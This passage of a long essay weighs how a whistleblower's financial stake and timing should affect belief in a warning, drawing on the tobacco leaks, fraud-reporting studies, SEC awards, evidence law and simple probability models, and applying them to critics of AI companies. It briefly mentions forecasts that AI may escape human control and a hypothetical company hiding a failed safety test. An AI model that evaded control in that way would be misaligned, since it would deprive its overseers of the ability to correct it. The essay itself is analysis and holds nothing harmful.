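Williams had a doctorate in theatre and had worked odd jobs before a Louisville law firm hired him in 1988 at $9 an hour. The firm represented Brown & Williamson, and he sorted the company's records for use in smokers' lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013) recounts that he carried papers out in his clothes for four years. He said he realised in 1990 that he had a moral duty to tell the world about the papers.

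He failed to interest a reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor. In 1993, after the firm had laid him off and he had had heart surgery, he sought money from Brown & Williamson. He blamed his illness on smoking its cigarettes and on job stress, and his lawyer demanded $2.5 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) reports that the lawyer offered to return the papers but threatened to demand them in court if the company did not settle. If the company had paid, the public might never have seen the papers.

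Brown & Williamson obtained a court order forbidding Williams to discuss the papers, even with his own lawyer. He eventually took copies to Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer working on the state's tobacco lawsuit, and the copies reached Congress in 1994. Scruggs bought Williams a house and a 30-foot sailboat, and gave him $3,000 a month for more than a year, nearly twice what a full-time job at $9 an hour would have paid. Williams said he had received a loan, according to the Portland Press Herald. Scruggs later paid him a further $1.5 million when the company dropped its lawsuits against both men.

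Former colleagues had called Williams "a conniving opportunist" in statements for the company, and in 1996 he said, "You can call me Robin Hood ... you can call me a prostitute." His colleagues may have been right, but his money, like Haugen's backing, could not alter documents that already existed. In July 1963 the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The company also sued Williams for theft, which he compared to "telling the judge that somebody stole your dope", and the suit made it very hard for the company to argue that the papers were forgeries.

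Brown & Williamson could still argue that his selection was misleading. His job was to find sensitive documents, so he was unusually well placed to take the worst ones. The company responded to the leak by releasing other studies that it said showed nicotine was not addictive. But researchers could read the leaked papers at a university library in San Francisco, and later lawsuits made many more of the industry's files public. Haugen's readers had no comparable way to see the Facebook files she had not taken.

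### Which of Wigand's claims held up

Wigand's best-supported claim is that the company had long known nicotine was addictive, because Yeaman wrote so directly in his memo. But Wigand is not an independent witness to the older research. He told Brenner that he learned of two important nicotine-related projects from the 1970s only by reading Williams's papers after he had left. His own contribution was to describe how managers talked while he worked there. He said they understood that they were in a "nicotine-delivery business".

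Company documents also supported Wigand's claim that Brown & Williamson used ammonia compounds to help smokers absorb nicotine. *Tobacco Firm Shows How Ammonia Spurs Delivery of Nicotine* (Freedman, 1995) described two of the company's internal reports on the practice more than three months before CBS broadcast his interview.

The most important court ruling came a decade later, when a federal judge found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006) that cigarette companies had deceived consumers about smoking in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. She found that for decades they had falsely denied the health risks, and that they had also falsely denied controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. She held Brown & Williamson liable along with other companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Wigand testified at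 the trial, but the judge also had the companies' own records. An appeals court upheld part of the decision, and the companies had to publish corrective statements on addiction and nicotine, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

Wigand's story about the minutes is harder to settle. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of the leaked papers, examined how industry lawyers helped choose which research to fund. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Kessler's finding that lawyers had carried out policies of destroying documents. This makes it more plausible that Wells edited the minutes, but does not prove it. Wells denied it under oath and testified that the chief executive had asked Wigand to produce a revised version.

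Documents showed that coumarin stayed in the pipe tobacco until at least 1992. The company later removed it but insisted the additive had never endangered smokers. Wigand weakened his case by testifying that the company had put rat poison in the tobacco, a statement he later called "scientifically incorrect". Coumarin is only chemically similar to a compound used in rat poison.

Wigand's account of his conversations with Sandefur remained his word against Sandefur's, and the company called it false. Wigand also accused Sandefur of perjury for telling Congress, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." Prosecutors never charged Sandefur. The company's files could show that the statement was wrong, but it was much harder to prove that Sandefur did not believe it.

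### How far the comparison with technology firms goes

Many technology workers would recognize Wigand's position. He earned far more than he could elsewhere, depended on his employer for health cover his family badly needed, and could not describe his work without risking a lawsuit. Wynn-Williams had also relied on Facebook for health cover. Like Brown & Williamson, Meta has answered its critics partly by attacking their performance and character. But Meta's public statements about Haugen's junior position were mild compared with Brown & Williamson's 500-page dossier on Wigand, which covered his marriage and his dry cleaning.

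The comparison is limited because Wigand's claims were easier to check than Coxon's. By 1996, scientists had agreed for more than 30 years that smoking causes disease, and smoking was killing about 425,000 Americans a year, so nobody needed to trust Wigand to believe that cigarettes were dangerous. His evidence was about what the company knew and did, which investigators could compare with its files. Coxon's main warning is a forecast about AI systems that do not yet exist, so no company archive or health survey can settle it.

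Tobacco executives also denied in public what their lawyers and scientists had written in private, which is why Yeaman's memo was so damaging. If someone at Anthropic wrote in a similar memo that AI might be catastrophic, leaking it would reveal little, because the company's leaders already say so openly. A leaked document would be more useful if it showed that an AI company had hidden a dangerous test result or skipped a safety check it had promised to make. Critics of AI companies can also make claims of this kind, and outsiders could check them against company records, as they did Wigand's.

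Coxon's position is closer to that of a tobacco scientist in the 1950s. Kessler found that between 1953 and 1964 the evidence against smoking was growing and the companies privately recognised the danger, but scientists had not yet reached a consensus. If a company scientist had resigned in 1958 and given up a fortune to warn smokers, the sacrifice would have mattered more to the public than in 1996, because there was less other evidence. But the scientist could still have pointed to people who already had lung cancer.

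## What studies of corporate fraud show about money and whistleblowing

All the critics described so far eventually spoke, so their cases can't show how often money keeps employees quiet. Researchers have mostly studied that question in cases of corporate fraud, because lawsuits and fines leave records they can count. They have found fairly good evidence that a financial cushion or a reward makes employees more likely to report fraud, and weaker evidence that owning shares in the firm makes them less likely to do so.

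### Stock options at firms that misreport

When managers overstate profits, the share price rises too high, and every employee with shares or options is richer until someone finds out. Options usually lose a larger fraction of their value than shares do when the fraud is discovered. Suppose a share trades at $30 because of a fraud and would otherwise trade at $15. An accountant with 1,000 options to buy at $20 has a paper gain of $10,000 and would lose all of it on discovery, while a colleague with $10,000 of shares would lose half.

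Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, tested whether firms that misreport give ordinary staff more stock options. They studied 663 firms sued over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. From the start of the alleged misreporting until its discovery, these firms granted rank-and-file employees options equal to an average of 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at the control firms. That is over 50% more, but Fortune (2017) put the increase at only 14%, so the size of the effect depends a great deal on the comparison. Misreporting firms that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

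Call and colleagues think the pattern fits managers who want to discourage whistleblowing, but there are also innocent explanations. An inflated share price makes options attractive to recruits and lets a firm save cash, so a misreporting firm might grant more of them even if no manager was thinking about whistleblowers. Staff at a firm that seems to be booming may also be less suspicious. And since only a few employees see enough of the accounts to recognise a fraud, giving options to thousands of people would be an expensive way to silence those few. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects.

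The sample also leaves out any firm where options discouraged reporting so well that nobody discovered the fraud, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. However, research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) linked large equity grants to ordinary staff with closer attention from the people who monitor a firm's accounts, which would make a fraud harder to hide. Shares might even encourage reporting, because long-term shareholders gain if someone stops a fraud before it grows, according to *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a 2020 conference paper. This argument is most convincing for employees who can't sell their shares for years.

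Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, owned shares in the company and did warn about it, though only internally. In August 2001 she wrote to its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Enron asked its lawyers about the risks of dismissing her. Over the next two months she sold Enron stock for less than $50,000, and critics later faulted her for selling when she knew things that other investors did not. Enron went bankrupt that December, and the public learned of her letter only in January 2002. The sale was self-interested and possibly improper, but it suggests that she believed what she had told Lay.

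### Who exposed large frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5% of the frauds in the sample, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). So people with an obvious financial motive to accuse a company are sometimes right. The sample contains only frauds, so it can't be used to measure how often such accusers are wrong.

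Of 17 employee whistleblowers in the study, 14 (82%) were dismissed, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Dyck and colleagues concluded that employees "seem to lose outright from whistleblowing". The sample is very small. These employees had also exposed frauds at large companies, so they may have suffered more than someone who reports a minor fraud to a regulator.

Employees in health care had a stronger financial reason to expose fraud than employees in other industries. The American government pays for much of the country's health care, and the False Claims Act lets a private person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries.

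The gap is consistent with rewards working, but health care also differs in other ways. A clerk who files false bills sees the fraud directly, while few employees at a manufacturer see how head office records its sales. The health-care group was also small, since the study covered only 216 cases in total. In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues reported that rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits. Later researchers have tested that claim with far more cases.

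### Unemployment benefits as a cushion

Losing a job is one of the most expensive consequences of reporting an employer. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce that cost but are unrelated to how dangerous a particular workplace is. When benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator.

Violations and penalties rose along with complaints, which suggests that the additional complaints concerned real hazards that employees had known about but not reported. The effect was concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if the increase had an unrelated cause, such as a weak economy.

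This is probably the best evidence that money can delay an honest warning, though it concerns workplace hazards rather than fraud, and the sums are modest. A dismissed warehouse worker may need an unemployment cheque to pay the rent, but it would make no difference to most engineers at Anthropic.

Wealthy technology employees usually have both money to fall back on and a great deal to lose. Ines, the invented engineer with a four-year grant, has $2.5 million in vested shares at month 25 and another $2.3 million that she would lose if the firm dismissed her. The benefits study suggests that her vested shares should make it easier for her to speak, and the options study suggests that her unvested shares should make it harder, but neither shows which effect would be stronger.

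Money is only one reason employees stay silent. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that many employees don't know that whistleblower programmes exist, or doubt that a regulator will investigate. An employee who doubts this may stay quiet even with a large financial cushion.

### Do rewards attract bad claims?

Critics argue that rewards tempt disgruntled employees to file weak cases and to go straight to the government without giving the firm a chance to fix the problem. The best test of these claims is *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), which examined 5,138 whistleblower lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012.

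A whistleblower starts such a case by filing a complaint in secret. The Justice Department investigates, usually for a couple of years, and decides whether to join. If it joins, a successful whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the whistleblower can pursue the case alone and, if successful, receive 25% to 30%.

Dey and colleagues studied rulings by three American appeals courts, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, that made whistleblower lawsuits more lucrative. One of the rulings let whistleblowers claim more damages than they had alleged at the start. Each ruling bound only the lower courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare the change there with the change elsewhere over the same years, a method known as difference-in-differences. If lawsuits rose everywhere in 2003, the comparison removes that rise and leaves only the additional increase where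 the rewards had grown.

After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case. The share of cases it joined rose by about 3%, as did the share that settled. These results suggest that the larger rewards did not mainly attract baseless lawsuits, since the department would probably have dropped more cases quickly and fewer would have settled. Employees were also no less likely to complain inside the firm before suing.

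The rise in settlements is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. Two of the three rulings increased what a company could lose in court, which gives it a reason to settle even a doubtful case. The 1994 ruling took away the department's power to veto settlements in cases it had not joined, so it may have joined more cases just to keep control of them. To check whether the department had become more active generally, the researchers looked at fraud cases it started itself and found much smaller changes. This is some evidence against a general increase in activity, but it doesn't rule out companies settling for fear of larger losses in court.

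The longer investigations are harder to dismiss, since prosecutors have little reason to spend extra months on a hopeless complaint. So the study is good evidence that larger rewards did not flood the courts with worse claims. Still, fewer than 30% of the lawsuits settled, which the researchers take as a sign that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence.

Whistleblowers tend to deny that money motivated them. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had brought major cases against drug companies. Nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company, and all 26 interviewees said that the reward had not been their motive. People have an obvious reason to deny a financial motive, but the lawsuit figures are consistent with their denials. A 6.9% increase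 means that about one lawsuit in 15 in the affected courts depended on the extra money. The other 14 would have been filed without it, although a smaller reward was already available.

### What whistleblowers lost and gained

Dey and colleagues also found that, of 897 employees who had complained internally before suing, 37% said the firm had dismissed them and only about 20% reported no retaliation. The researchers found career profiles for 89 people, who took about a year on average to find another job. For 52% of them, the new job was as good as the old one or better.

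One, five and ten years later, whistleblowers earned about $5,500 to $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues from the same firm. Against that, the researchers set an expected reward of about $140,000:

18.5% chance of a settlement × $3.8 million average settlement × 20% share ≈ $140,000

Ten years of lost income at $6,500 a year comes to $65,000, so whistleblowing seems to pay on average. But by the same figures, about one whistleblower in five gets $760,000, typically after four years, while the rest get nothing and still suffer the damage to their careers.

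The estimated loss of income is also probably too low, because the researchers could not see tax returns and instead used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. A nurse who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would appear to have lost nothing. Even so, the results are less bleak than those of the earlier study, in which 14 of 17 careers were ruined or damaged, and they come from a much larger group.

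### The SEC's award programme

The False Claims Act covers fraud against the government. For fraud against investors, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and only if they volunteered original information.

Suppose Ines reports that her firm has lied to investors, and the SEC fines it $20 million. If the firm pays in full, she receives 10% to 30% of the money, or $2 million to $6 million. If it goes bankrupt and pays only $5 million, she receives $500,000 to $1.5 million. If the fine is $900,000, she receives nothing, because the case is below the $1 million threshold. When the maximum award would not exceed $5 million, the SEC normally starts from the full 30%, so a collected fine of $10 million would usually bring her $3 million.

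The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct or waited unreasonably long to report it. It reduced awards for delay in eight cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from three the year before, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). An employee who withholds evidence of fraud until her shares vest may therefore lose part of her award. But the SEC had used the information in all eight cases, so it did not treat the delay as a reason to think the whistleblowers were wrong.

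| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | Total awards | Awards to individuals | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | More than $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | More than $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | More than $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives the latest results, published on 16 November. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thought the agency was still less generous than in the years of very large awards.

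The yearly totals vary widely because a few large awards make up much of the money. In April 2026, one person received more than $50 million for information about a company that had misled investors about one of its units (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*, 2026). That was about a third of the year's total. Future awards also depend on how much the SEC collects now. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. Even if whistleblowers' tips had led to all of those orders and every company paid, the awards could not exceed about $330 million.

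Most people who send tips to the SEC receive no award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, though two individuals sent some 12,000 of them. It turned down 275 people who applied for awards and permanently barred five for repeatedly making frivolous claims. Rewards evidently attract some nuisance applicants, and the agency has to spend time screening them out.

The programme may prevent fraud as well as uncover it. In Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimate that it has made corporate financial fraud 12% to 22% less likely, depending on the calculation. Nobody can count undetected frauds, so the estimate is somewhat uncertain. The article also cites an investigation in which Bloomberg accused the programme of often ignoring its own rules and of enriching law firms that had hired former agency officials.

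### Why warnings about AI are harder to study

Prosecutors investigated fraud claims and joined only some of them, which lets researchers say that rewards didn't ruin the claims' quality. Coxon's forecast that AI may escape human control has had no comparable investigation, so there is no way yet to count how many such warnings are sound. He also couldn't have received an SEC award for it. People who warn about a lawful but risky product can instead make money from sources like book deals and donations, which go to critics who attract attention, whether or not anyone confirms what they say.

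The sums also differ greatly. An expected reward of $140,000 is about three years' pay for the ordinary employee in the False Claims Act study. For Ines at month 25, it is 6% of the value of the unvested shares she would lose. Results from people earning $50,000 a year may be a poor guide to how people with millions at stake behave.

The findings about options don't fully apply to AI firms either. The accountant in the earlier example would lose everything because the share price would fall below the $20 exercise price. At Anthropic, the average option lets its holder buy a share for $2.91, and the shares listed at $83. A 20% fall in the share price would reduce the value of such an option by about 21%, so bad news would affect an option holder only slightly more than a shareholder.

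None of these studies used vesting dates, and nobody seems to have published a study of AI firms that does. OpenAI may have made one possible when it abolished its vesting cliff in late 2025. If the cliff had been keeping worried newcomers in their jobs, then after the change more newcomers should have left in their first months, and fewer just after the old cliff date, than at firms that kept a cliff. A researcher would need the companies' personnel records to check. Even then, the comparison could show only when people left. So few of them go on to criticise the firm in public that one or two resignations could change a result about critics.

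## Should money and timing change how a warning is weighed?

The fraud studies cover thousands of cases, but a listener usually has to judge one critic, who may be rich and may have kept quiet while getting rich. Some people discount such a warning because of the money. Others say only the claim matters, and still others welcome the wealth because it lets the critic speak.

### The case for each answer

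In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something the layperson can't check. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought the layperson should trust the disinterested expert if the other has a reason to mislead and there is no other evidence to go on. He cited a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

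The drug researchers may not have lied, since interests can also distort what sincere people believe. An engineer waiting for her shares to vest has a reason to dwell on reassuring facts, but once she is promoting a book, she has a reason to dwell on alarming ones. Delay also makes her look inconsistent. If she says that a product could kill millions but helped build it until her last share vested, she acted as if the danger were not urgent. Listeners who give late critics full credit also make waiting more attractive, which was Farrell's complaint about repentant technology executives.

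People who would ignore motive can argue that doubts about a speaker don't make the speaker's claim false. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) uses the example of a parent who smokes but tells a child not to. The child answers, "You smoke yourself." This inconsistency may be a good reason to question the parent's credibility, but it doesn't show that the parent is wrong that smoking is unhealthy.

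Walton also asked whether the speaker can explain the inconsistency, and whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility at all. The parent can explain that nicotine is addictive. A critic who waited for her shares might say she had a sick child, or that she only gradually understood what she was seeing. If she has published the company's own test results, her character hardly matters.

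Critics also face a cruder attack, which *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) calls situationally disqualifying. The attacker claims that something in the critic's situation makes it inappropriate for them to criticise at all. An example is Marcus's remark that it was "low-class" for Acton to attack the company that had made him a billionaire.

But listeners can ignore motive only when they have something else to judge. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if people outside the field can't tell whether it is true, and many insider claims are esoteric to nearly everyone. When Coxon describes what his colleagues said privately, listeners can judge his account only by what they know about him.

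People have long argued that financial security protects independence. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will", and the American constitution forbids Congress to cut a serving judge's pay. Universities give professors tenure for a similar reason. Employees with savings can pay a lawyer, refuse severance and manage without a reference. The unemployment benefit study suggests that even modest financial support encourages honest complaints. If the public dismisses everyone who could afford to speak, it will hear mostly from people who are unusually brave or have little to lose.

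Wealth doesn't free people from every pressure. Palihapitiya withdrew his criticism of Facebook even though he no longer owned any of the company. Wealth also doesn't make a claim true. The argument is a good reason to be glad that rich critics exist, but readers still have to judge how far to believe them.

### How courts treat interested witnesses

Until 1843, English common law barred people with a financial stake in a case from testifying in it. Parliament then removed most of the bar, complaining that such rules often obstructed the search for truth. People with a stake in a dispute often know the most about it, as employees do about their company.

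Modern courts generally let interested witnesses testify and let the other side expose their interest. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), a bank robbery case, the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to show that a defence witness belonged to the same secret prison gang as the defendant, and that its members had sworn to lie for one another. The jury still heard the witness and decided how much weight to give his testimony.

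American courts also treat statements against interest differently from other hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, and courts normally exclude it. They make an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

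In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the person making it. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's car, and he confessed but said that the drugs belonged to someone else. The Court reasoned that people can mix damaging admissions with convenient claims. It also helps to judge each of a critic's claims separately. Ho's claim that OpenAI was overvalued went against his interests, but it shouldn't lend credibility to his claim about a shortage of training data, which suited his new business.

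Another rule deals with timing. When lawyers accuse a witness of inventing a story from an improper motive, the other side may answer with an earlier statement in which the witness said the same thing. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the earlier statement must predate the motive. By that standard, the most useful date is often when a critic first expressed the worry, perhaps in an email to a manager. Aschenbrenner's forecast meets the standard if, as he says, he put it in writing before he had a fund to promote.

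These rules mostly decide what a jury may hear. How much to believe is a question about probabilities.

### The arithmetic of a late warning

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, a listener starts with the odds they would have given before hearing the evidence and multiplies them by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

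Suppose there are 1,000 AI firms, each with one researcher well placed to notice a serious hidden danger. All the numbers here are invented. The danger is real at 200 of the firms, so before anyone speaks, the chance that it is real at any one firm is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the danger is real, the researcher has a 50% chance of warning the public. If it isn't, the chance is 5%, because some researchers warn anyway because they are mistaken, resentful or seeking attention.

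The likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, which is 10. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 10 gives 10 to 4, or a 71% chance that the danger is real. Counting firms gives the same answer, because 100 of the 140 warnings the public hears are true.

Now suppose that each researcher has unvested shares, and that the shares deter half the true warnings and half the false ones. The public hears 50 true warnings and 20 false ones, so each is still 71% likely to be true. If the shares only delay half of each kind by a year, a late warning is as likely to be true as an early one.

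The delay can still do great harm. If a dangerous product injures 1,000 people a month, 6,000 people are hurt while a researcher waits six months for her shares. Listeners can fairly blame her for the delay and still believe her warning.

This result assumes that the shares hold back true and false warnings in the same proportion, which they might not. Someone who has seen a real danger may find it harder to stay quiet than someone with a vague worry or a grudge. Suppose that 60% of the researchers with true warnings speak before their shares vest, but only 20% of those with false ones do. Early warnings would then deserve much more belief than late ones.

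| Invented case | True warnings | False warnings | Likelihood ratio | Chance the danger is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shares involved | 100 | 40 | 10 | 71% |
| Shares silence half of all critics | 50 | 20 | 10 | 71% |
| Researchers who speak before vesting | 60 | 8 | 30 | 88% |
| Researchers who wait for vesting | 40 | 32 | 5 | 56% |
| Book deals and donations double the false warnings | 100 | 80 | 5 | 56% |

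The proportions could also differ for reasons unrelated to courage. If a firm grants the most shares to the people who know most, the shares will suppress well-informed warnings more than ignorant ones, and the warnings that are still made will be worse on average. On the other hand, people who stay longer see more. A newcomer who resigns in her fourth month may misunderstand something that a colleague with four years' experience would recognise as harmless.

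How much a delay counts against a warning also depends on what the warning predicts. If an engineer says that a factory could explode any day, but kept working inside it for six months until her shares vested, her staying is evidence against the claim. The same wait is much weaker evidence if she predicts a disaster in ten years.

Nobody has measured these proportions for AI companies, so a listener who knows only that a critic left after vesting has little reason to discount her warning heavily. The listener should look for signs that she knew about the problem earlier, such as messages to colleagues.

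### What a sacrifice can prove

A critic who gives up money seems more believable than one who only talks. The economist Michael Spence explained why in a 1973 paper on education and hiring. In his simplest example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit costs weaker workers 1 and better workers only a half. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with one and a half units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education raises a worker's pay by 1 but costs a weaker worker 1.5 and a better worker 0.75, so it is worthwhile only for the better workers. Employers can then use education to identify them.

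Giving up money signals honesty when the net cost is higher for an opportunist than for an honest critic. Forgoing a $500,000 grant costs both the same sum, so any difference must come from what they get in return. The honest critic gets to say what she believes. The opportunist gets attention and perhaps a book deal. If those are worth $200,000 to him, he won't give up the grant. If he expects $800,000 from publishers and donors, he will, and listeners can no longer infer much from the sacrifice.

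Even a perfect signal of this kind shows only that the critic is sincere. Many people have given everything they owned to prophets who wrongly predicted the end of the world. Suppose that in the invented firms all the true warnings are sincere, and that 30 of the 40 false ones come from honest people who misjudged the danger and 10 from opportunists. If every honest critic gives up a fortune and no opportunist does, counting only the critics who made the sacrifice excludes just those 10 false warnings, and the chance that a warning is true rises from 71% to 77%.

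The same sacrifice adds more credibility when the critic reports something she saw. If she says that her manager deleted a failed safety test, she is less likely to be honestly mistaken, so a larger share of false reports will be lies. With 10 honest mistakes and 30 lies, the sacrifice raises the chance that her report is true from 71% to 91%. Coxon's lost grant therefore supports his account of his colleagues more than it supports his forecast.

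Most criticism costs nothing to make, and economists call this cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough. In a simple version of their model, a critic knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants its response to match the danger, so a danger of 40 calls for a response of 40. The critic always wants a response 10 points stronger.

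If the regulator believed exact numbers, the critic would add 10 to each one, so the regulator can't take them literally. But the critic can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 30. The regulator then responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". At a danger of exactly 30, the critic would like a response of 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 she prefers 15, and above 30 she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie.

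So a known bias makes the critic's message vaguer but not worthless. But if she wanted a response 25 points too strong, no message from her would be believable. In the model, the regulator knows how biased she is, and she can't prove anything. Haugen's documents avoided this problem because Facebook's slides were genuine whatever she wanted regulators to do.

### What silent colleagues show

Companies under attack often point out that other employees aren't complaining. In the invented example, the researcher's warning puts the chance of danger at 71%. She might have ten colleagues who know as much as she does and decide independently whether to speak. If each would also speak half the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, silence from all ten would be strong evidence against her, lowering the chance of danger to less than 1%.

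But suppose that unvested shares cut each colleague's chance of speaking to a tenth, to 5% if the danger is real and 0.5% if it isn't. Ten silences then lower the chance that the danger is real only from 71% to 61%, because each colleague would almost certainly have kept quiet either way. If one lawyer's email frightened all ten, their silence is even weaker evidence, because they did not make ten separate decisions.

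Silence is more informative when a person would lose little by speaking. A former employee who has sold her shares and signed no promise of silence has less reason to hold back, although Barnes's account of OpenAI shows that confidentiality agreements and loyalty to friends can still restrain her. By the same reasoning, employees who speak up despite large unvested holdings, as Hubinger and Marks did at Anthropic, deserve attention.

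A second person's agreement counts as evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman illustrated this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that even a thousand of them add nothing to his word. If a colleague would back the critic 80% of the time whether or not she is right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his support doesn't change the chance of danger. If he would back her 80% of the time when she is right and 40% when she is wrong, the ratio is 2, and his support raises the chance of danger from 71% to 83%.

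The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add something if she chose her leader carefully, since her choice is evidence that he is reliable. In practice, it is hard to find out how each AI researcher reached their view. Agreement among colleagues who read the same essays and eat lunch together may be little stronger as evidence than one person's opinion, while an outside engineer who found the same fault in a separate test adds a great deal of evidence.

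### Whether frightening warnings advertise AI

Criticism normally hurts shareholders, so a critic who still owns shares seems to be speaking against her own interest. Some sceptics think AI is an exception, because when a company calls its software dangerously powerful, customers may conclude that it can easily handle routine work such as accounting.

The sceptics had an early example in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-writing model, GPT-2, and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Several researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and OpenAI released the full model that November. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, later coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and then worries about the consequences. In 2023 the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant argued that AI companies wanted the public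 to be afraid because fear helped them sell their products.

Sceptics add that talk of extinction can draw attention away from present harms such as biased decisions or lost jobs, and that strict safety rules may suit large companies that can afford to follow them. Goldman described a related danger in science, where a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding. People whose salaries depend on AI being dangerous have that incentive even if they own no shares.

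The other side can answer that industries rarely sell products by calling them dangerous. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades denying that cigarettes were deadly. The fear also existed long before the AI companies did. In 1951, when nobody had an AI model to sell, the mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Most of the academics who shared the worry in the 2022 survey, before the boom in AI valuations, had little to gain from it. Executives who tell legislators that their product may kill everyone are also inviting them to restrict it.

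Whether a shareholder gains or loses money by giving a warning depends on how investors react. Suppose an AI company's shares trade at $100. A warning convinces investors that the company's models are stronger than they had thought, which adds $6 to the share price. It also makes a law that would halve the company's value 10 percentage points more likely, which subtracts $5. The shareholder who gave the warning gains $1 a share. If the warning makes the law 20 points more likely instead, she loses $4 a share.

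Nobody can estimate those figures well. Anthropic's listing at least lets outsiders see how the company's share price moves after a warning. But the price swung so sharply in the first two days of trading that it will be hard to isolate the effect of one resignation letter.

Listeners can judge a warning better by weighing each of its claims separately, as the court did with the confession in *Williamson*. The claim that AI will soon be immensely capable probably helps AI shareholders, but the claim that a particular company doesn't know how to control it probably doesn't. A demand for strict limits on training, if met, would cost them a great deal. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is poor advertising, as is Coxon's proposed limit on training.

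The sceptics' theory better fits vague statements from executives, especially those that praise the product's power and ask for nothing that would burden the company. Even then, it supplies only a motive, since a product could be dangerous even if the company profits from saying so.

### How audiences judge interested speakers

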